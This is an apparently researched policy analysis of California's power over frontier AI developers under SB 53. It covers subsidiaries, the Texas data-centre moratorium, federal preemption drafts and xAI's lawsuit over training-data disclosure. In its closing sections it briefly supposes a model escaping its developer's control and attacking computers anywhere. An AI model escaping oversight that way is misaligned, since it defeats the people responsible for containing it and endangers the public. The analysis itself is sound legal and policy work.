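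In early December, Texas was issuing environmental permits again and had no moratorium in force. The grid audit was still unfinished. The grid operator had heard from 433 of 465 large users by 5 November and planned to publish its findings on 10 December.

Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. She wants the moratorium to last until the legislature passes what she calls "real protections" (Foxhall, 2026, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*). Mesa reports that she can replace Abbott's directives immediately and choose who chairs the utility and environmental commissions. But only the legislature can change the law, and most bills it passes in the spring would not take effect until September. Twenty-three of the 31 state senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, already support repealing the sales tax exemption.

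It is unclear what a pause would cover. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, wrote to Hinojosa after the election about finishing projects that already had permits. One of its executives said she had made clear that such projects could go ahead, but *CoreWeave writes to Texas governor-elect on data centres* (Constantin, 2026) found no statement from her saying so and reported that her team had not explained how a pause would work. Since winning, Hinojosa has said that she doesn't hate data centres and looks forward to working with Musk if Texans benefit.

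None of this makes Texas stricter than California about AI models. Abbott's audit covered each project's ownership, subsidies, and effects on electricity, water and neighbours, but not which models the computers would train or whether those models might be dangerous. A developer that moved its researchers to Austin to avoid a California testing rule would need none of the disputed permits and could keep using computers in Tennessee or Indiana.

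Texas has become less attractive for a company that wants to build its offices and data centres in the same friendly state. Within five months, its Republican governor turned against the tax break he had signed, stopped issuing permits and then resumed issuing them. A company planning to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years would have to allow for another reversal. Politicians also have less reason to protect data centres than research offices, because data centres employ relatively few people once built.

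Other states may be no more welcoming than California. New York's governor imposed a moratorium on new hyperscale data centres in July, and lawmakers in more than a dozen other states considered similar limits. In November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry won only one. This opposition makes it harder to build data centres almost anywhere, so it gives developers no particular reason to stay in San Francisco. But it weakens the claim that a company leaving California can count on a permanently friendly government.

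### What subsidiaries are for

A subsidiary is a company that another company controls. The law treats it as a separate person, with its own contracts, employees and debts, even if the parent owns every share. AI developers use subsidiaries for ordinary reasons that have little to do with California.

One reason AI developers set up foreign subsidiaries is to contract with customers abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have Irish subsidiaries that deal with many of their European users. This gives European regulators a local company to supervise, but it barely affects California's leverage, because the state's consumer rules protect people in California.

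Companies also use subsidiaries to employ staff abroad, as OpenAI does in Britain. A company with staff in London would need some arrangement of this kind even if California had no AI laws.

Subsidiaries can also hold intellectual property, often to reduce tax. Until 2020 Google licensed much of its technology outside the United States through an Irish company that was resident in Bermuda for tax purposes. A developer could similarly have a subsidiary own a model's weights. That alone would not take the model outside SB 53, because the act applies to the company that trained the model, regardless of who owns it.

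A subsidiary's registered address alone may not determine which courts can hear claims against it. If executives in San Francisco made all the important decisions for an Irish subsidiary, California could argue that the subsidiary's principal place of business was in California. The argument would be much weaker for a London laboratory with its own managers.

### The affiliate question in SB 53

SB 53 defines an affiliate as any person that controls a company, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The law uses the term only to measure revenue for the $500 million threshold. It defines a frontier developer as the "person" who trained the model or "initiated the training", without mentioning affiliates.

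Counting affiliates' revenue closes one loophole. If Google gave all its training work to a new subsidiary with no customers, Alphabet's revenue would still make that subsidiary a large developer. The definition leaves open whether the parent has any duties of its own when a subsidiary does the training.

A San Francisco company could have an Irish subsidiary that trains a frontier model on rented computers in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI already plans to use a large site that the Emirati company G42 is building there. The subsidiary would meet the definition of a frontier developer, but California might have trouble suing it. The state would prefer to sue the parent, which is based in California.

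The state's best argument is that the parent "initiated" the training. That word must add something to "trained", and it naturally describes a company that approves a project, pays for the computers and orders the work to start. Courts must also interpret the act liberally, and letting a parent avoid every duty by putting a subsidiary's name on the project would defeat the act's purposes.

*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) offers some support. The US Supreme Court held that a parent company was not liable under a federal pollution law merely because it owned a subsidiary with a chemical plant. The parent would be directly liable, however, if it had itself managed the plant's operations, particularly those connected with pollution. A California court could apply the same reasoning to a parent whose own managers ran the training project.

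The parent would reply that the legislature included affiliates only for revenue, and courts often treat such a difference as deliberate. Company law also treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate persons unless there is good reason not to. The parent could add that any owner approves its subsidiary's budget. It could also argue that California's presumption against applying its laws abroad favours a narrow reading, because the engineers were in Dublin and the machines were in the Emirates.

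A gap in the rules on releasing a model strengthens the parent's position. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes the model available to a third party. If the subsidiary gives the model only to its parent, it could argue that the parent is not a third party. The parent could then sell the model to the public and argue that it is not a frontier developer because it did not train anything. If both arguments held, neither company would have to publish the report.

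Training a new model through a foreign subsidiary would not exempt a parent company that had ever trained a frontier model itself. The act covers any person who "has trained" one, and such a developer must publish a report when it deploys "a new frontier model". The act does not say that the developer must have trained that particular model. A developer that trained its earlier models in its own name would therefore owe a report when it deployed one trained by its Irish subsidiary.

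If the parent fine-tuned the subsidiary's model in San Francisco, the state could argue that the parent had trained a frontier model, because fine-tuning counts towards a model's total computation. The parent could respond that the definition of a developer also requires the person to have used, or to intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and that its own share was small.

| Who did what | Who is probably the frontier developer |
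| --- | --- |
| Parent's managers planned and started the run; subsidiary's engineers carried it out | Both companies |
| Parent only provided money; subsidiary's managers made the decisions | The subsidiary |
| Subsidiary trained the model; parent fine-tuned it and sold it | The subsidiary, and arguably the parent |
| Parent had trained an earlier frontier model; subsidiary trained the new one | Both companies, with the parent owing a report if it releases the model |
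| Another company rented out the computers and did nothing else | The customer that ran the training, not the landlord |

A court would probably decide the case on who was really in charge. That favours California, because a large training run is among the most expensive things a developer does, and senior managers in San Francisco are unlikely to leave the decision to a subsidiary. To escape California's authority reliably, they would have to give up control of the model their business depends on. Most of the evidence of who approved the run would also be at headquarters, where the state can demand it.

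The whistleblower rules bind a "frontier developer", so if only the Irish subsidiary had that status, a safety researcher employed by the parent in San Francisco might lose the special protection for reporting a catastrophic danger. She could still rely on section 1102.5 if she reported a violation of the law.

The legislature could fix most of this by adding affiliates to the definition of a frontier developer. By 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update that definition, which will give the legislature an occasion to consider the change. However, the act directs the department towards technical developments and international standards more than corporate structure.

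### Google DeepMind as a real case

Google comes closest to the hypothetical company, with managers in Mountain View and many researchers in London. Epoch AI links Google DeepMind to data centres in Nebraska, Iowa, Ohio and several other states. DeepMind's British company has long earned most of its revenue by doing research for other parts of Alphabet.

If the London staff trained a frontier model alone, the British company would be a frontier developer, and Alphabet's revenue would make it a large one. But teams in both countries work on the Gemini models, so Google in Mountain View would struggle to argue that it had no part in training them. That argument became even weaker in 2026, when Google gathered Gemini's leaders in California.

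Google would gain little from disputing this. It sells Gemini to Californians and has published a safety framework under DeepMind's name since 2024, before any state required one. The distinction would matter more for an experimental model that London researchers developed, tested and used only among themselves. If managers in Mountain View had no part in that work, California would have a weak case for requiring a report on the model's risks.

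### What California can still supervise

California's power to demand documents mostly still applies when the computers storing them are outside the state. A party to a California lawsuit must produce relevant records in its "possession, custody, or control", and a log file in Texas is within a company's control if its engineers can open it from San Francisco. The same rule usually covers a wholly owned subsidiary's records if the parent has the right to obtain them, though foreign privacy law can delay their production.

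California courts also keep their power over a company based in the state when its computers are elsewhere. A judge in San Francisco can order a developer based in the city to stop a test, and punish the company if its managers let the test continue on computers in another state. The judge can't send an inspector into a data centre in Memphis or tell a Tennessee utility to disconnect it. Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI depends much more on what managers decided and told the public than on where the computers were.

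California's supervision of people is less complete. The state can protect and question researchers who work in San Francisco, but it would need help from British courts to compel testimony from someone in London. A developer could therefore limit what Californian witnesses know by giving a sensitive project to a foreign team, even if the parent company's managers remained responsible for it.

California's most serious loss is the ability to check developers' claims independently. SB 53 relies on companies to describe their own models, and the state can't compare those descriptions with what the computers at out-of-state sites are running. Tennessee or Indiana could share a site's electricity records, which would show roughly how heavily its computers had been used. But these records would seldom show that a developer had stayed below 10^26 operations, since the largest sites can do that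 much computing in days and often serve several customers at once.

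## How federal law could remove the leverage

Congress could pass a law overriding many of the duties California imposes on AI developers, even if no developer moved its offices. Lawyers call this preemption, and Congress can do it because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law.

A federal statute can expressly preempt state law by naming the kinds it overrides. If it doesn't, a court may still find a state law preempted because a company cannot obey both laws, because the state law obstructs what Congress wanted, or because Congress has taken over the whole subject. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that states may not regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants. But it let California halt construction of new ones because the state's reasons were economic. A year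 later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, it held that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out damages under ordinary state law for a worker's plutonium contamination.

California's car standards have always depended on permission from Congress. In June 2025 President Donald Trump signed resolutions withdrawing federal approval for several of the newest, and California sued to restore it.

### The executive order of December 2025

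Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

A president cannot preempt state law simply by signing an order. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead gives federal agencies a series of tasks:

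- The US attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- Commerce must deny states on that list some of their remaining federal broadband money, and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
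- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

The order singles out only one state law for criticism, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But Trump also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 consists mostly of disclosure duties, so it is an obvious candidate.

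The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The FCC must start its work within 90 days of the list's publication. An FCC standard would come closest to preemption without a new statute, but the commission's powers come from laws on telephones, broadcasting and similar services. A court might well decide that those powers don't cover an AI laboratory's safety reports.

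The president's power to withhold federal money has legal limits too. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that the president could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authority from Congress. California could make the same argument if the president withheld grants over its AI laws.

### The Justice Department's task force

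The attorney general created the task force in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that a state law stays in force until the department sues and a court blocks it. The article adds that Commerce must first refer the law to the task force, but the order's wording also lets the task force challenge laws that Commerce has not referred.

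As of early December 2026, the task force was not publicly known to have sued over California's AI laws. The Justice Department's best-known case is in Colorado, where xAI sued in April to block the state's discrimination law. The department asked to join the case, arguing that the law violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. It objected that the law requires companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups but permits some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

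That argument would not work against SB 53, which has nothing to do with discrimination. The department could argue that SB 53 violates the dormant Commerce Clause, but it would struggle to argue preemption. Congress has passed no frontier safety law that SB 53 could conflict with, and a conflict with the president's policy does not invalidate a state law.

The order does not seem to have deterred other state legislatures. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, a law on frontier models, joining California and New York.

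### What SB 53 concedes to federal law

California's legislators expected federal rules and made three concessions to them in SB 53. One is that the act does not apply where federal law preempts it. This changes little, since the Constitution already gives federal law priority over state law.

The act's second and larger concession is that it yields where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Suppose a defence agency hires a developer to build a model under a contract that forbids any disclosure about it. The developer could then leave that model out of its reports to California, even though Congress had never voted on the question. The word "strictly" should limit this to cases where the developer cannot comply with both the contract and the act. But if the contract is secret, the state may have to take the developer's word for what it requires.

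The third concession lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules for reporting safety incidents, if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent and aim to reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chose to follow the federal rules would not have to send its reports to California. Breaking those rules would still violate SB 53, however, so the attorney general could seek penalties over reports that were not owed to the state.

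These clauses make SB 53 easier to defend in court and harder to portray as an obstacle to national policy. They apply equally to a developer in Texas, so California gave up as much leverage from access to its market as from developers' location in the state.

### The bills in Congress

By September 2026 members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most detailed public plan for preempting laws like SB 53 is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. They had not formally introduced it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

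Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that she agreed because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model announced that spring. LawAI also observed that both were relatively junior and neither appeared to have their party's backing.

*Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes a preemption clause that would override state and local laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models". The clause would leave in place laws of general applicability, common law remedies (rights to sue that judges have developed), and laws on using or deploying AI. It would expire after three years.

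The draft would replace many of the state requirements it removed. Large developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks and report incidents by SB 53's deadlines. Fines could reach $1 million a day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Developers would also have to hire federally licensed auditors, whereas California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53.

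State attorneys general could ask for the incident reports and audits and seek injunctions. California's attorney general might therefore learn more about OpenAI under the federal act than under SB 53, but Florida's and Alabama's would have the same powers.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It also quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about dangerous AI.

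Senators were negotiating a stricter bill. Their draft would impose a duty of care on developers, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### Which of California's powers would survive

The table applies the Obernolte–Trahan wording to California's main tools. A court would have to interpret the final text, so the last column is a forecast.

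| Californian tool | Main source of the power | Likely result under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53's frameworks and transparency reports | Market access | Displaced, with similar federal duties instead |
| SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use | Location | Probably displaced |
| SB 53's whistleblower sections | Location | Uncertain |
| AB 2013, on disclosing training data | Market access | Displaced |
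| SB 942, on marking AI-generated content | Market access | Partly displaced |
| Laws on how companies deploy chatbots | Market access | Survive |
| Unfair Competition Law, over misleading customers | Market access | Survives |
| Unfair competition and nuisance claims over unsafe testing | Mostly location | Survive, but a court might limit the remedies |
| General whistleblower law and the ban on non-compete clauses | Location | Survive |
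| Charity supervision and the 2025 agreement with OpenAI | Charitable assets and location | Survive |

The entries for AB 2013 and SB 942 are based on a list of affected laws from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The sponsors wanted disclosure rules to apply only to frontier developers, but AB 2013 also covers start-ups.

SB 53's internal-use summaries are harder to classify. The federal framework would have to cover "internal and external deployment decisions", which suggests that the sponsors consider a company's own use of a model a kind of deployment. California could therefore argue that its summary requirement is a law on deployment, which the draft would leave in force. The developers would reply that this reading would preserve half of a statute the sponsors plainly meant to replace, and a court would probably agree with the developers.

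The whistleblower sections apply only to companies that train large models, so a developer could argue that they target AI development. California would answer that they regulate employment. If the state lost, a researcher in San Francisco could still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code if she reported a violation of the new federal act, and on the draft's own whistleblower section, which covers contractors and provides double back pay. But as Trahan's office describes it, the draft's section protects only reports of violations of federal AI law. A researcher who reported a catastrophic danger that broke no law could end up with less protection than she has now.

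The suit against OpenAI would probably continue. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of developing and testing AI models without adequate safeguards, but the state's legal claims come from laws that apply to every business. OpenAI could still object to particular remedies. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a clause preserving common law claims did not protect a claim that conflicted with a federal car safety standard. If federal officials had approved OpenAI's method of containing its models, a California judge might not be able to order a different one.

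The Senate plan would make such conflicts more common, because it would let officials block individual models. The Supreme Court's decisions on medical products show how unpredictable the result could be. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred most of an injured patient's state claims. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not bar such claims. The device statute expressly preempted state requirements, while the drug statute had no such clause. The exact wording of a federal AI law would therefore matter more to California than the law's general purpose.

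Preemption along these lines would make California's power over frontier safety depend more on developers being located in the state. California would lose the publication duties it can impose on companies wherever they are based, but would keep its authority over workers, witnesses and charities. Its advantage over other states would grow, because New York and Illinois would also lose their frontier laws and have far fewer of the developers' researchers to protect or question.

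California would still have less power overall. It would probably lose the internal-use summaries, the SB 53 duty that depends most on a developer's location. The state's general laws work mainly after something has gone wrong. The attorney general could question engineers in San Francisco about an escaped model, but would depend on the federal rule to make the company assess that model beforehand.

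The loss might be temporary. Preemption makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it, so California could presumably enforce SB 53 again when the three years ended, unless Congress extended the clause.

### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill still pending then will lapse.

Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so neither party can settle the question alone. Preemption with nothing in return failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

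In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Democrats have already prepared proposals. In October one House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risks.

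Democrats could plausibly accept preemption of state frontier laws if Republicans accepted stronger federal duties for developers. California's own members of Congress could support that bargain without wanting weaker regulation. Preempting general state law would be harder to negotiate, because a Democratic majority that wants more lawsuits against developers is unlikely to abolish the nuisance and consumer claims that states already use.

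### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

A developer can challenge a California law in federal court without waiting for Congress to act. AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024, required developers to publish summaries of their training data from 1 January 2026. Three days before that deadline, xAI sued Attorney General Bonta in federal court.

The law applies to generative AI systems that companies make available to Californians. According to LawAI, a developer must describe the general sources, purpose and approximate size of its datasets, and disclose whether they include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. The developer does not have to publish the datasets themselves.

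xAI made three arguments. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported, and argued that the state was taking its property. It also argued that the law forces it to speak, and that the wording is too vague to follow.

In March 2026, the district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from a group that supports the law, the judge allowed xAI to bring the case but found that it had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three arguments. Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile published disclosures.

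xAI appealed, and on 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

The argument about speech could affect far more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that much depends on how strictly the judges review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to have a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. The district court used an intermediate test. California prefers a lenient test, which requires only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose. If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny broadly, SB 53's reports could be vulnerable too.

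Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups supporting California, told Transformer that he thought the courts would probably side with the state, but an earlier case gives some reason for doubt. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another of Elon Musk's companies persuaded the Ninth Circuit to block part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A summary of datasets is more factual than those reports. But SB 53 makes a company explain which capabilities it considers dangerous and why, which looks more like the opinions at issue in *X Corp.*

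SB 53 is less vulnerable than AB 2013 to the argument about property. It lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, as LawAI points out, and AB 2013 has no equivalent provision.

Unlike preemption, a First Amendment ruling against compulsory disclosure would also threaten the safety reports in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, because the amendment limits Congress as well as the states. But a Ninth Circuit decision would bind federal courts only in the western states, so New York could keep enforcing the RAISE Act unless federal courts there or the Supreme Court took the same view.

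xAI's headquarters in Palo Alto made little difference to any of this, because AB 2013 depends on having users in California. Suing costs a tiny fraction of what moving a laboratory would, and a win removes the rule completely. Companies that dislike a Californian disclosure law will probably go to court long before they call a removal firm.

### Whether one state should have this influence

According to DLA Piper, Trahan and Obernolte justified a single national rule partly because companies build AI systems in one state and people use them in all 50. About one in nine Americans lives in California. Someone in Ohio is affected by California's AI policy but cannot vote for the legislators who make it.

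Location leverage makes this objection stronger, because few states have it over any one company. California has it because an industry happened to grow up around San Francisco Bay.

The objection applies whether California's rules are too strict or too lenient. The state collects a lot of tax from technology companies, while a catastrophe caused by one of their models could happen anywhere, so California might regulate less strictly than the country as a whole would want. People in other states have as much reason to fear lenient rules as overly cautious ones.

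California's defenders can reply that states have long regulated dangerous work within their borders. Texas inspects chemical plants whose products are sold nationwide, and few people think it should stop because customers in other states can't vote there. SB 53 also doesn't prevent other states from making their own rules or Congress from passing a law.

The comparison with chemical plants has a weakness. People who live near a plant face most of the danger from an explosion, which gives their state a special claim to regulate it. A model that escapes its developer's control can attack a computer in Ohio as easily as one in Oakland, so Californians have no greater stake in preventing that than other Americans. California has a better claim on practical grounds, because it already has courts, investigators and employment laws where the work takes place.

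That claim is strongest for rules about how companies treat their employees and whether they tell officials the truth, and much weaker for decisions about which models Americans may use. Congress therefore has a weaker reason to object to the reports SB 53 requires than it would have had to object to SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would instead preempt state laws aimed at developing models, which happens mainly in California, and leave in place laws on the use of models, which are used everywhere. This division makes sense if developing a model is like designing a product for a national market, but less so if it is also hazardous work at a particular site, where local inspectors might notice something federal auditors had missed.

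Congress has regulated workplace safety without choosing a single regulator. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets a state run its own programme if it is at least as effective as the federal one, and California does so. A federal AI law could similarly set minimum duties for every developer while letting states inspect the AI laboratories within their borders more closely.
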